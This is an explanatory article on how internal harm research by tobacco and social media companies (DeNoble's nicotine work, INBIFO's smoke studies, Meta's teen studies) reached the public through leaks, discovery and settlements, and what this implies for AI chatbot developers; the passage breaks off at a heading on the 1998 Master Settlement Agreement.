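# What internal harm research in tobacco and social media predicts for AI companies

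## What is internal harm research, and how do outsiders get to see it?

Internal harm research is any study, survey, experiment or data analysis that a company runs on whether its product harms its users. A company might do this work because a manager is worried, a product team wants to fix something, or a regulator has started asking questions. Often only the company can do it, because it holds the usage records and can change the product for some users but not others. Cigarette makers studied smoking, and social media companies studied the mental health of their teenage users. In both industries, much of the research reached the public late, and a good deal of it came out through the courts. Developers of AI chatbots are now in a similar position because they hold records of conversations that outside researchers cannot see.

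Internal harm research includes studies that look for harm and find none. Anyone trying to judge a product needs those results as well as the alarming ones.

### What companies study

The cheapest method is a user survey. A photo-sharing service, for example, might ask a sample of teenagers whether they felt worse about their bodies after using it last week. The answers show how people feel and what they blame for it, but they rarely establish whether the service was the cause, since unhappy teenagers may also use the service more.

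Log analysis uses a service's records of what people do on it. A chatbot developer might count the conversations each week in which a user talks about suicide. Logs cover every user, including those who never answer questionnaires, but they record only behaviour, and someone has to decide which patterns count as harm.

Experiments give stronger evidence about causes. The company changes something for one group, leaves a comparable group alone, and measures the difference. In a deactivation study, some users temporarily stop using a service, and researchers compare them with others who continue. Meta scientists and the survey firm Nielsen worked on one in 2020, called Project Mercury. According to Reuters' *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025), people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social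 comparison. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

Laboratory toxicology applies to physical products. A cigarette maker, for example, paints tar on the skin of mice and counts the tumours. This can identify a dangerous substance before enough customers have fallen ill to show up in statistics, though a mouse's dose differs from a smoker's. The closest equivalent in AI is the pre-release test, in which a developer might send a model messages in the voice of a distressed user and record how often it replies with something dangerous. Developers publish some of these results in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and known risks. Pre-release tests measure only what the model does, so studying how its replies affect users requires surveys, logs and experiments after launch.

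### Five routes to the public

Internal harm research is private at first. It becomes public when the company publishes it, an employee leaks it, an opponent in a lawsuit obtains it, a regulator demands it, or a settlement requires its release. Different people choose the documents in each case, so what is missing also differs.

When publication is voluntary, the company chooses the study, the wording and the date, and readers can't tell what it left out. Companies do have some legitimate reasons for keeping research private. In August 2026 a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should not release its user research. He said a famous leak had shown him that such research would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented," according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. Publication also gives opponents material to use against the company.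 Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence*, a commentary on two 2026 verdicts against Meta, argues that OpenAI will find it hard to present itself as a neutral conduit because its system card describes in detail how it shapes its model's output. The commentary also concedes that defence lawyers would point to the card as a warning to users. A cautious company lawyer who read both arguments might well advise publishing less.

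In a leak, an employee rather than the company chooses what to release, but the employee can copy only what their account can open. The best-known case is the 2021 Facebook leak by Frances Haugen, a former product manager. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that a Harvard laboratory received roughly 20,000 images and more than 800 internal documents from the leak. Researchers at Harvard's Shorenstein Center found 19 internal studies in the papers that accompanied the whistleblower report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, along with material on Project Daisy, a plan to make like counts on users' posts less visible.

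Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Some questions are asked in writing and others in a deposition, which the U.S. District Court, District of Minnesota's *Glossary of Terms* defines as a question-and-answer session before trial and outside the courtroom. In federal cases, Rule 26 lets a party ask for anything unprivileged that bears on a claim or defence and is proportional to the needs of the case (University of Iowa, *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*). In judging proportionality, courts consider which side has access to the information, and this should help people suing a company over its own research.

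The opponent's lawyers write the requests for documents, the company's lawyers search the files and decide which documents answer them, and a judge settles disputes. Discovery normally doesn't get far unless the suit survives the company's first attempt to have it dismissed. Internet companies usually make that attempt under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields them from liability for what their users post. According to Stanford Law School, the 2026 cases against Meta reached discovery because the plaintiffs challenged the design of the platforms and Meta's statements about safety, rather than the content of users' posts.

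The public may never see documents that a company's opponent obtains in discovery, because a court can issue a protective order to keep them confidential. Rule 26 allows a judge to do this for "good cause", and its list of things to protect includes "confidential research", which could reasonably describe harm research. Reuters examined the biggest defective-product cases that federal courts had consolidated over twenty years and found that in 45 of them, broadly worded orders let the parties mark almost any document as confidential.

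The standard for keeping a document secret is supposed to rise once a lawyer files it as evidence. Claims Journal (2019) explains that the party must then give a reason for secrecy and the judge must approve it. In most of the big consolidated cases, however, the plaintiffs' own lawyers cited the earlier confidentiality claims as their reason, and judges rarely asked for a better one. Cortese, a retired advocate of confidentiality, defended this to Reuters, saying that company files remain private even in a public court case. That is reasonable for recipes and personnel records, but much harder to accept for a study of whether the product injures its buyers.

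A regulator can demand research without suing anyone. The US Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer written questions. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies that offer companion-style chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, asking how they test for harm to children. Confidentiality law limits what the agency may share from their answers, so the public tends to get a summary, sometimes years later and with the companies' figures combined.

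The last route is a settlement, in which the two sides can negotiate the release of documents. If a court enters the settlement as an enforceable order, called a consent judgment, a company that breaks a promise to open its files risks punishment for contempt of court. Settlements can release far more files than a leaker could. The model for making them public is the UCSF Industry Documents Library, which the University of California, San Francisco set up in 2002 for the tobacco industry's litigation documents. UCSF Library reports that North Carolina's settlement with the e-cigarette maker Juul opened nearly 3 million documents. According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library, the $7.4 billion settlement proposed for the opioid maker Purdue Pharma and members of the Sackler family would require Purdue to publish more than 30 million.

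Settlements can also keep documents secret. Petrie-Flom Center's *Court Secrecy in Drug Product Liability Cases* (2019) describes a brief in which two groups of historians asked an Ohio court for "full and permanent access" to the opioid records, because they feared that the companies would bargain for secrecy in settlement talks. Most product liability cases end in settlement, and as Claims Journal notes, the confidential documents usually stay confidential afterwards. An injured person with medical bills has little reason to turn down money so that the public can see the documents, though a state attorney general has more.

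### What plaintiffs want, and what privilege keeps from them

Plaintiffs want harm research mainly because it can show what a company knew. A failure-to-warn claim alleges that a company knew, or should have known, of a danger and did not tell users. Justia's *Failures to Warn Supporting Products Liability Legal Claims* stresses that a manufacturer can be liable for a risk it reasonably should have known about, even if it did not actually know. The Ninth Circuit's *7.13 Integrated Product Manufacturer's Duty to Warn*, an instruction that federal judges in the western states can give to juries for one narrow class of products, uses the wording "knew or had reason to know." A plaintiff can therefore win without any internal study, but a study shows what the company actually found, so the jury does not have to hear arguments about what a sensible company would have found.

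When thousands of people bring similar claims, a court may try one or a few first. The outcome of such a bellwether trial does not decide the other cases, but it shows both sides how jurors react to the evidence and roughly what the remaining claims are worth. Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* reported that Meta was in the middle of a bellwether trial in August 2026 when it agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and change Facebook and Instagram. The judge soon approved the deal, which covered 29 states. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that she also raised concerns at the hearing about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege.

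Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold from an opponent confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. It exists so that people will be candid with their lawyers. It protects the communications but not the underlying facts, so a company should not be able to hide a survey by copying a lawyer in on it. Under Rule 26, a company that withholds a document as privileged must say so and describe it well enough for the other side to assess the claim.

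Opponents often suspect that companies claim attorney-client privilege too broadly. In September 2026, lawyers suing Meta complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the shorthand for withheld documents. A federal judge ordered Meta to review its privilege claims on 300 documents again, according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*, but that order is not a finding of abuse.

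The crime-fraud exception removes the privilege when the client used the lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud. Its most important application to harm research so far is the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, from October 2025. The District of Columbia was suing Meta under its consumer protection law and wanted four documents in which Meta researchers passed on advice from the company's lawyers. Judge Yvonne Williams wrote that in two of them, the advice was to remove portions of research that showed Meta's knowledge of teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use those portions. Another concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health. Williams found probable cause, as the exception requires, that Meta had sought the advice in order to commit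 a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct, and had misused it. She ordered Meta to produce the documents, but said she was not being asked to decide whether Meta had actually done any of this. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed," according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

Two California courts reviewed the same documents in January 2026 and refused to apply the exception. U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, describes the courts' reasoning. The federal court had sworn statements from the employees and found that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both still existed. The state court held that advice on the direction of future research, how to characterise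 it and whether to publish it stays privileged, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. The District's own appeal court still declined to overturn Judge Williams's orders in July 2026, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). In a separate dispute over a slide deck that Meta's lawyers had wanted altered, a federal magistrate judge rejected the exception but made Meta produce more versions of the deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

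The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice object that Judge Williams's standard, advice that "obfuscates" liability, could cover almost any advice on reducing legal risk. They are probably right that the word is too loose. The California approach also has a weakness, because it deals with a study that someone destroyed. If lawyers persuade a company not to run the study at all, there are no findings to hand over, and the privilege may cover the reason.

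### When outsiders can use it

Outsiders can use a disclosed piece of harm research if they know it exists, can read all of it, can check it against the data, and receive it in time to act on it.

Few outsiders even know that a given internal study exists. *Mountains of Evidence*, from the newsletter After Babel, points to a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies, all of which became public through leaks or litigation. The newsletter's writers argue that social media harms teenagers. Nobody outside Meta can say what share of the company's internal studies these 31 represent. The catalogue makes Meta's products look worse than they are if leakers and plaintiffs choose the most damaging studies, but it may make them look better if lawyers prevented the most worrying projects.

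Someone with the full study can see the questionnaire, the sample size and the caveats, as well as the sentence a lawyer quoted in a complaint. Earlier drafts also matter because a finding can soften between versions of a slide deck.

Checking findings against the data is the hardest condition to meet. Leaks and settlements typically release reports about the data, not the data itself. Discovery can reach the datasets, because Rule 26 covers electronically stored information, but a protective order may prevent an expert who analyses them from showing anyone else the work. Users' privacy is a legitimate obstacle to sharing the data. Without it, an outsider who doubts a finding, whether it shows harm or no harm, can rely only on the company's own analysis.

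How soon outsiders need to see internal research depends on the decision somebody has to make with it. The Harvard archive of the Facebook leak opened to the public in October 2023, nearly two years after the laboratory received the files. In October 2026 lawyers publicly filed newly unredacted documents that, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, describe Meta rebuffing internal efforts to study its effect on teenagers' health. The consolidated federal litigation over those effects had been running since at least October 2022. Project Mercury dates from 2020, and Reuters reported its results in November 2025. An Instagram user who was thirteen in 2020 was an adult, or nearly one, by then. AI developers replace their models much faster than that, so a finding that took five years to surface would probably concern a model withdrawn long before.

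## What did tobacco companies learn about smoking, and how did they keep it secret?

In mid-December 1953 the heads of most of the large American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Scientists had just reported that cigarette tar caused tumours on the skin of mice, and the executives decided to respond together. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), the federal judge Gladys Kessler traced a joint campaign of fraud back to this period and ruled that the companies had recognised by 1953 that they needed to act together against the growing evidence.

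In January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in newspapers across the country. They described the health of the public as a duty "paramount to every other consideration in our business", said they believed their products were not injurious, and promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". A new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, would hand out the money. The companies later renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research.

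In 1954 the companies could still plausibly call the question open. Kessler found that scientists reached no consensus until the US Surgeon General's report of 1964, but also that the companies privately recognised the growing evidence before then. The promise is easier to judge by what the companies did with their own findings over the next forty years. Lawsuits eventually forced them to hand over their files, and UCSF Library now holds more than 14 million items from those files.

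### Nicotine

In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, general counsel of Brown and Williamson, wrote a memo about nicotine studies that the company's British parent had commissioned from the Battelle laboratory in Geneva. *The whole truth and nothing but the truth* (Diethelm, Rielle and McKee, 2005) quotes his conclusion that "nicotine is addictive." Yeaman wrote that the company was therefore "in the business of selling nicotine", a drug that he said worked on stress.

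Yeaman was a lawyer reading other people's experiments, so his memo is weak evidence about the pharmacology of nicotine. It is much better evidence that a senior officer of the company believed nicotine was addictive, 25 years before the Surgeon General declared it so in 1988. In 1994 the chief executives of the seven largest American tobacco companies each told Congress that nicotine was not addictive. Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at Brown and Williamson, later contradicted the company in public.

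Philip Morris had stronger evidence because it ran the experiments itself. In April 1980 it hired Victor DeNoble, an experimental psychologist, to set up an animal laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. Nicotine speeds up the heart and narrows the blood vessels, and the company wanted a substitute that would still have a rewarding effect on the brain without affecting the heart. *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, which the government filed in the case before Kessler, describes the search. Company chemists altered the nicotine molecule slightly and sent DeNoble each new version. A consultant at the University of Rochester tested promising versions on guinea pig intestine, where contractions suggested that a drug would affect the heart. Versions that passed went through behavioural tests in rats. DeNoble's group tested several hundred versions and found one good candidate,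 2'-methylnicotine.

A company would have little reason to look for such a molecule unless it thought its customers smoked for the drug. DeNoble testified that all of Philip Morris's nicotine research started from that premise, and that he never heard anyone there seriously challenge it. He didn't think he had ever seen a company document on nicotine research that mentioned taste.

The experiments that caused the trouble used a standard method called self-administration, in which a rat presses a lever to pump a drug into its vein through a thin tube. If rats press more for the drug than for salt water, pharmacologists call the drug reinforcing. DeNoble's rats did so for nicotine, as rats do for cocaine and heroin. This is one of the main tests for an addictive drug, though it can't show how hard people find it to give up cigarettes. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that nicotine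 matters only for flavour, since a rat can't taste what goes straight into a vein.

DeNoble and his colleagues wrote up the work in 1983, and the journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted their paper, but Philip Morris forced DeNoble to withdraw it. Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine* reports that the journal's editor, Herbert Barry, confirmed this in 1994 after federal investigators approached him, and said such a withdrawal was highly unusual. Jack Henningfield, a government pharmacologist, estimated that the withdrawal set the field back at least six years, until Canadian researchers did similar work. This is one expert's guess, but other specialists agreed that the paper would have been the first and best of its kind.

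Philip Morris replied that it had not censored DeNoble's research in general and that he had published some of his nicotine studies. It would not comment on the withdrawn paper. Henry Waxman, the congressman who released it, conceded that the company owned the research and probably had no legal duty to publish it. DeNoble left on 5 April 1984, eight months after Philip Morris promoted him. Waxman said the company closed the research group.

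### Smoke from the burning end

A smoker draws mainstream smoke through the cigarette. Sidestream smoke drifts off the burning tip between puffs and makes up most of the smoke that other people in the room breathe. By the 1980s the companies were fighting smoking bans in workplaces and public places, so the toxicity of sidestream smoke mattered to them. Philip Morris studied it at INBIFO, a laboratory in Cologne that the company had bought in 1970.

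In one 1982 experiment, INBIFO's staff exposed rats to smoke for 21 days. Some groups breathed mainstream smoke and others sidestream smoke, all from the same type of standard reference cigarette. According to internal reports quoted by Diethelm and colleagues, all the rats were exhausted at the end of each day's exposure. The mainstream rats recovered by the next morning, but the sidestream rats still had shaggy fur and made whistling and rattling sounds when they breathed. They also had worse damage to the lining of the nose. INBIFO's scientists estimated that it would take two to four times as much mainstream smoke to produce the same effects.

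Schick and Glantz (2005), in *Philip Morris toxicological experiments with fresh sidestream smoke*, analysed the results of the unpublished studies together. Inhaled sidestream smoke was about four times as toxic as mainstream smoke per gram of particles. When the laboratory put condensed smoke on animals' skin, sidestream smoke caused two to six times as many tumours per gram as mainstream smoke. The gases in the smoke caused most of the irritation and damage to the airways. The whole smoke was also more toxic than the sum of its main ingredients, so a company could not have estimated the danger by testing those ingredients one at a time.

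These comparisons are per gram, and a bystander breathes in far less smoke than a smoker does, so they don't mean that sitting next to a smoker is worse than smoking. Schick and Glantz also used the rat data to calculate a concentration that would be unlikely to cause acute harm in people, 2 micrograms per cubic metre of air, and concluded that ordinary indoor smoke is well above it. The lowest dose at which they report damage in the 21-day studies was a thousand times higher, at 2 micrograms per litre. Toxicologists build in wide safety margins when they go from rats to people, so the human figure depends more on judgement than the animal results do. The animal results look solid, partly because Philip Morris had a strong interest in finding the opposite.

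Diethelm and colleagues traced more than 800 INBIFO reports on sidestream smoke from 1981 to 1989. Schick and Glantz, in *In vivo experiments with sidestream cigarette smoke at Philip Morris Co*, counted at least 36 animal experiments between 1981 and 2000, so each experiment presumably produced many reports. INBIFO's researchers appear to have published nothing on sidestream smoke until 1994, and Diethelm and colleagues could not find the important toxicity results in print even after that. In one sign of a change of heart, a senior Philip Morris executive asked two colleagues in 1997 to help get INBIFO's passive-smoking studies into peer-reviewed journals, and said that publishing particular ones was critically important. But in 2002, in an American court, the company still rejected the statement that other people's smoke causes disease.

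Two of this account's three writers, Pascal Diethelm and Jean-Charles Rielle, had a personal stake in it. They had publicly accused Ragnar Rylander, a Swedish professor who worked with INBIFO, of secret ties to the industry, and he sued them for libel. A Geneva court found in December 2003 that their statements were true. The account relies mostly on quotations from the company's own documents, which anyone can look up.

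### How the companies kept control of the research

In 1969, Helmut Wakeham, a vice-president at Philip Morris, argued for an animal laboratory inside the company. "We must know more about our products than anyone else," he wrote, so that outsiders' findings would not take the company by surprise. The chief executive, Joseph Cullman, had serious reservations, but he agreed that contract research in Europe carried little risk of "unattractive repercussions in this country". When INBIFO, a German laboratory, came up for sale in 1970, Wakeham recommended it as a place to do things that the company was "reluctant to do in this country".

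Philip Morris bought INBIFO, a laboratory in Cologne, through a Swiss subsidiary and used Rylander as an intermediary with its scientists. He passed reports to the United States, and the Swiss subsidiary listed him as a consultant. From the 1980s he received $150,000 a year in fees and other compensation, according to *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society*. Philip Morris in Virginia still decided which studies to authorise. In 1977 a Philip Morris executive rebuked a researcher in Switzerland who had suggested sending samples straight to Cologne. "We have gone to great pains to eliminate any written contact with INBIFO," he wrote, and he suggested a "dummy" mailing address if the researcher disliked the usual indirect route. He also asked the researcher to return every copy of the letter.

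This roundabout arrangement helped Philip Morris in court. In March 1980 William Dunn, the manager of its psychology research group, said that when the families of dead smokers sued, the company argued that the industry was "ignorant of any relationship between smoking and disease" and that "no work is being conducted on biological systems" in its laboratories. Eleven days later DeNoble, whom Dunn had recruited, joined the company in Richmond to set up a laboratory for experiments on rats.

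The company kept DeNoble's laboratory secret even from its other scientists. DeNoble testified that the rats came into the building at night or very early in the morning. Only people at director level and above could get his reports because of the "sensitive nature" of his assignment, according to a 1983 memo recommending his promotion. For about two years, Dunn and Thomas Osdene, the director of research, forbade him to discuss the experiments with colleagues outside the project. Osdene was also Rylander's contact for INBIFO. Ian Uydess, another former Philip Morris scientist, described a kind of "inner company" that handled questions of smoking and health on a need-to-know basis and sometimes passed on results by word of mouth.

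Lawyers also helped choose the research. The Council for Tobacco Research sent ordinary grant applications to its Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of outside scientists. For the Council's "special projects", the industry's lawyers picked the scientists and subjects without going through the board. They paid other researchers from special accounts that lawyers controlled outside the Council. A study that a lawyer commissions to help win a case can still be honest, but readers would want to know who chose it and what happened to studies with results unfavorable to the industry. Kessler discussed the special projects and special accounts alongside the industry's efforts to develop expert witnesses.

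In a 1970 memo on the best programme for the Council, Wakeham admitted that the companies were interested in evidence that "denies the allegation" that smoking causes disease. He thought such evidence would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to get, so he considered alternatives. The Council could look for other causes of smokers' illnesses to get the industry "off the hook", but he expected little from that. It could cultivate expert witnesses, but their links to the industry would soon taint them. He preferred research that would produce information the industry could use directly.

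INBIFO's published work fits that preference. Some of its papers questioned whether cotinine, a chemical that the body makes from nicotine, was a reliable measure of how much smoke a person had breathed. Researchers on passive smoking relied heavily on that measure. Another paper linked lung cancer to green tea. The laboratory also ran experiments privately as trials. If the results looked useful, Philip Morris could recommend that the German manufacturers' association pay someone else to repeat the experiment so that it appeared independent. The European Environment Agency's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* concludes that the industry's main motive was to generate controversy about the risks. A company can do that even with accurate studies if it controls which ones the public sees.

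Once lawyers were involved in the research, the companies tried to withhold it under attorney-client privilege and the related protection for work product, meaning material that lawyers prepare for litigation. Shook, Hardy and Bacon, the industry's best-known law firm, drafted a report for Philip Morris analysing the nicotine studies of DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele, according to SourceWatch's *Attorney Work Product For Use of Counsel Only*. The company listed the draft as privileged. The privilege should not have covered DeNoble's data, though the report itself may well have deserved protection, since a lawyer defending a cigarette maker would need to understand its nicotine research.

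In 1990 Philip Morris asked the same firm whether American opponents could obtain INBIFO's files through discovery, and the firm said they could. Of the 53 papers that INBIFO published from 1972 to 1989, only eight mention tobacco, cigarettes, nicotine or lung cancer, although Philip Morris and its Swiss subsidiary provided nearly all of its work. From 1990 to 1998, 48 of 76 papers did. Diethelm and colleagues suggest that the lawyers' advice may explain the change, since secrecy was no longer guaranteed. They may be right, but passive smoking had also become a bigger political fight by then, and the company had more use for papers on tobacco.

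Some documents never reached the lawyers. A handwritten note that court papers attribute to Osdene set out rules for communicating with INBIFO. Telephone and telex were acceptable because "these will be destroyed". Important letters were to be sent to his home, where he would act on them and destroy them. Philip Morris was still losing evidence decades later, during the government's lawsuit. In July 2004 Judge Kessler found that eleven executives and officers "at the highest corporate level" had violated her order to preserve documents, according to the US Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies Home*. She barred them from testifying and fined the company $2.75 million.

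### The 2006 ruling and the companies' defence

The Justice Department had sued in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress wrote mainly to fight organised crime. To win, the government had to show that the companies had run a joint enterprise through a pattern of fraud. The trial began in September 2004 without a jury, so Judge Kessler decided the facts herself.

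In August 2006 Judge Kessler found that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud smokers and potential smokers in most, but not all, of the areas that the government had alleged. *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009) quotes her conclusion that, over about fifty years, different companies at different times had "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" and destroyed scientific reports. They had also intentionally made improper claims of privilege over many thousands of documents. She did not find that every company had done all of these things. Kessler concluded that the companies wanted to maintain their public positions on smoking, protect themselves in lawsuits and avoid regulation.

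Kessler was especially critical of the industry's lawyers. Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes her criticising them for hiding witnesses' ties to the industry, devising policies for destroying documents and making baseless claims of privilege. She called their conduct a "sad and disquieting chapter" in the history of their profession. But the government had not sued the lawyers or their firms, so they never had to answer these findings as defendants.

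The companies disputed nearly all of it. In Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), they argued that the promises in the Frank Statement were not false when they made them, and that they had kept those promises during the decades the Council existed. They denied scheming to deceive the public about addiction, and disputed claims that they had censored research and destroyed documents. They also argued that the government was trying to turn ordinary injury claims into fraud, that their statements had not mattered to people's decisions to buy cigarettes, and that any misconduct had ended long ago.

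The argument about the Frank Statement is stronger than it may sound, because scientists had not reached a consensus in 1954 and the Council did fund outside research for decades. But the companies had promised to put health before business, and that promise still mattered in 1982, when INBIFO's rats were having trouble breathing. Funding university biologists doesn't make up for withholding a company's own toxicology results. The argument about buying decisions has some force for smokers, who had heard plenty of warnings from other people by then, but much less for bystanders, who weren't buying cigarettes.

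Philip Morris and its parent company, Altria, said they would appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. The newspaper called the ruling largely a moral victory for the government, because Kessler imposed only minor penalties. She complained that an appeals court had restricted what she could impose. That court had ruled that the government could not use RICO to take away the companies' past profits. Her *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* prohibited further racketeering in the cigarette business and barred the companies from any part in running the Council for Tobacco Research or its sister organisations.

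In 2009 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the findings of liability, except those against the Council and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group. It threw out four parts of Kessler's order and sent them back for further proceedings, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA*. The judges rejected the companies' free-speech defence because the First Amendment does not protect deliberately false or misleading statements. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

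## How did the tobacco documents become public, and what did they change?

Judge Kessler could quote the cigarette companies' private memos because others had already forced their disclosure. For forty years the companies had kept nearly all of them out of court. Walburn (1999), in *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*, reports that the lawsuits of the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s produced virtually no internal documents. The suits of the 1980s, including *Cipollone*, a New Jersey smoker's case, produced about 1.7 million pages.

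The companies also made suing them ruinously expensive. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) quotes a 1988 memo in which a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds explained that the company won by making its opponents spend all their money. In 1993, after ten years of tobacco cases, the law firm that brought *Cipollone* asked to withdraw from them, partly because of the cost.

### The paralegal's copies

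In 1988 Merrell Williams, a former drama teacher who had taken some paralegal classes, joined Wyatt, Tarrant & Combs, a Louisville law firm that represented Brown and Williamson. The Los Angeles Times' *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco* (2013) describes his job as going through boxes of company records and marking the sensitive ones for review. This work was part of the company's preparation for lawsuits, and it gave a junior employee access to its most damaging papers. Williams was a smoker in poor health, and what he read outraged him so much that he began smuggling documents out, according to PBS.

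On 12 May 1994, a box of the papers reached Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The sender gave the name "Mr. Butts", after a talking cigarette in the comic strip *Doonesbury*. PBS reports that the box held 4,000 pages, while Glantz (2025), in *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here*, gives 1,381 documents and about 9,000 pages for the university's original collection. A week after the box arrived, ABC broadcast a story about the papers. Glantz appeared in it, but ABC did not identify him as the source because he wanted time to write about the papers before any lawsuit began.

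Glantz deposited the papers in the university's library, and Brown and Williamson sued to have them removed. The university argued that they were already in the public domain and that scholars should have them. A San Francisco court agreed on 25 May 1995, and the California Supreme Court rejected the company's appeal on 29 June, according to *Background on the Documents that Appear on this Web Site*.

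The *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) devoted an issue to the papers that year. Its articles described how lawyers had controlled both Brown and Williamson's own research and the industry's grants to outside scientists. An editorial accused the industry of "suppressing, manipulating, and distorting the scientific record." Glantz and his colleagues titled one article "Looking Through a Keyhole at the Tobacco Industry". The title fits because Williams could copy papers only from Brown and Williamson and its British affiliates.

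### How Minnesota got 35 million pages

Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the industry in August 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers. The companies offered the state the documents they had already produced in other cases. Many lawyers thought those documents and the Williams papers were enough, but the state refused the offer.

Brown and Williamson had produced 1,350 pages before 1994 and produced more than four million in the Minnesota lawsuit. Philip Morris went from about 140,000 pages to more than six million. British American Tobacco (BAT), Brown and Williamson's parent, had never produced any before and produced several million. Ciresi and colleagues put the total at about 35 million pages. They were the state's lawyers and write from the winning side, though most of their account rests on court orders and company documents.

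The companies objected to almost every request. Their lawyers claimed not to understand terms such as "smoking and health" and "addictive". The state's best move was to ask for the indexes that the companies' lawyers had been compiling since the 1980s. R.J. Reynolds told the court that it had spent $90 million on its index. The companies said the indexes were protected work product.

Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick ordered the companies to hand over the plain facts in their indexes, such as each document's date, author, recipient and title, but let them keep back anything that showed a lawyer's opinion. He reasoned that five lawyers working twelve-hour days would need nine years to read the nine million pages then expected. The dispute lasted sixteen months and took eight orders from Fitzpatrick, and the companies appealed as far as the US Supreme Court. Once the state had the indexes, its lawyers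 could see which documents existed and ask for specific ones.

### The 39,000 privileged documents

The companies withheld more than 230,000 documents as privileged or as lawyers' work product, and they wanted a ruling on each one. Fitzpatrick calculated that even at five minutes per document, the review would take one person more than six years. Brown and Williamson's lawyer suggested starting with about twenty documents and said "we'll see" about the rest.

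Fitzpatrick decided instead to sort the documents by subject, such as scientific research, advertising or public statements about health. The companies declined to propose categories, so he used the state's. A court-appointed special master, Mark Gehan, then read a random sample, held hearings and made a recommendation for each category. When the companies learned which documents Gehan had drawn, they dropped their privilege claims on many of them. Gehan kept those documents in the sample because removing them would have skewed it.

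In February 1998 Gehan recommended the release of about 39,000 documents, according to the Minnesota Daily's *State wants judge to allow release of tobacco documents*. Many contained science and no legal advice, so the privilege had never applied. One was a 1955 report by Alan Rodgman, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, titled "Lung Cancer - Smoking Studies". Its title page didn't mention a lawyer, but in its list of withheld documents the company described it only as a report to help its lawyers give advice on "a smoking and health issue".

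For other documents, Gehan relied on the crime-fraud exception. He had already developed his test on the papers of Liggett, a smaller cigarette maker that had settled and given up its privilege claims. He asked whether fraud was more likely than not, a stricter standard than the probable cause Judge Williams required in the District of Columbia's case against Meta. But he also counted a failure to research the safety of a product, or to warn of bad results, as "criminal or fraudulent conduct". That goes well beyond the ordinary meaning of fraud, and a merely negligent company would have good reason to object.

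The companies argued that ruling by category denied them due process. They had a point, because judging a category from a sample will misclassify some documents, although the errors can also favour the companies. Minnesota's appeals court held that they had waited too long to complain, and the state's Supreme Court called line-by-line review "an impossibility". On 6 April 1998 the US Supreme Court refused to delay the release. McCallum (1998), in *Court official recommends chunk of tobacco documents stay sealed*, reported that Gehan had recommended keeping more than 200,000 other documents secret, so the state got roughly one in six of those it had challenged.

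### Why the settlement included a depository

The case settled on 8 May 1998, just before it was due to go to the jury. The companies agreed to pay Minnesota an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years and Blue Cross $469 million.

A document depository already existed in Minneapolis, and BAT had another in Guildford, England. Fitzpatrick had ordered the Minneapolis depository in 1995 to help the lawyers manage discovery. At first he barred the public from seeing documents until someone introduced them as evidence. In March 1998 he opened more than 33 million pages to the public at the companies' request. The Los Angeles Times' *Minnesota Ordered to Make Public 33 Million Pages of Tobacco Data* (1998) reports that Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, had called that request a public relations ploy. The companies may not have been risking much, because few outsiders could have searched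 so many pages without a good index.

That access might have ended with the case, because companies usually insist on getting their records back when they settle (Lentacker, 2021, *The Opioid Documents*). Minnesota's lawyers believed that the industry had won for decades by keeping its files hidden, and they wanted later plaintiffs and health researchers to have them. The settlement therefore required the companies to keep both depositories open for ten years at their own expense and to release their internal indexes (Los Angeles Times, *Big Tobacco Settles Minnesota Lawsuit for $6.6 Billion*).

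### The document terms of the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement

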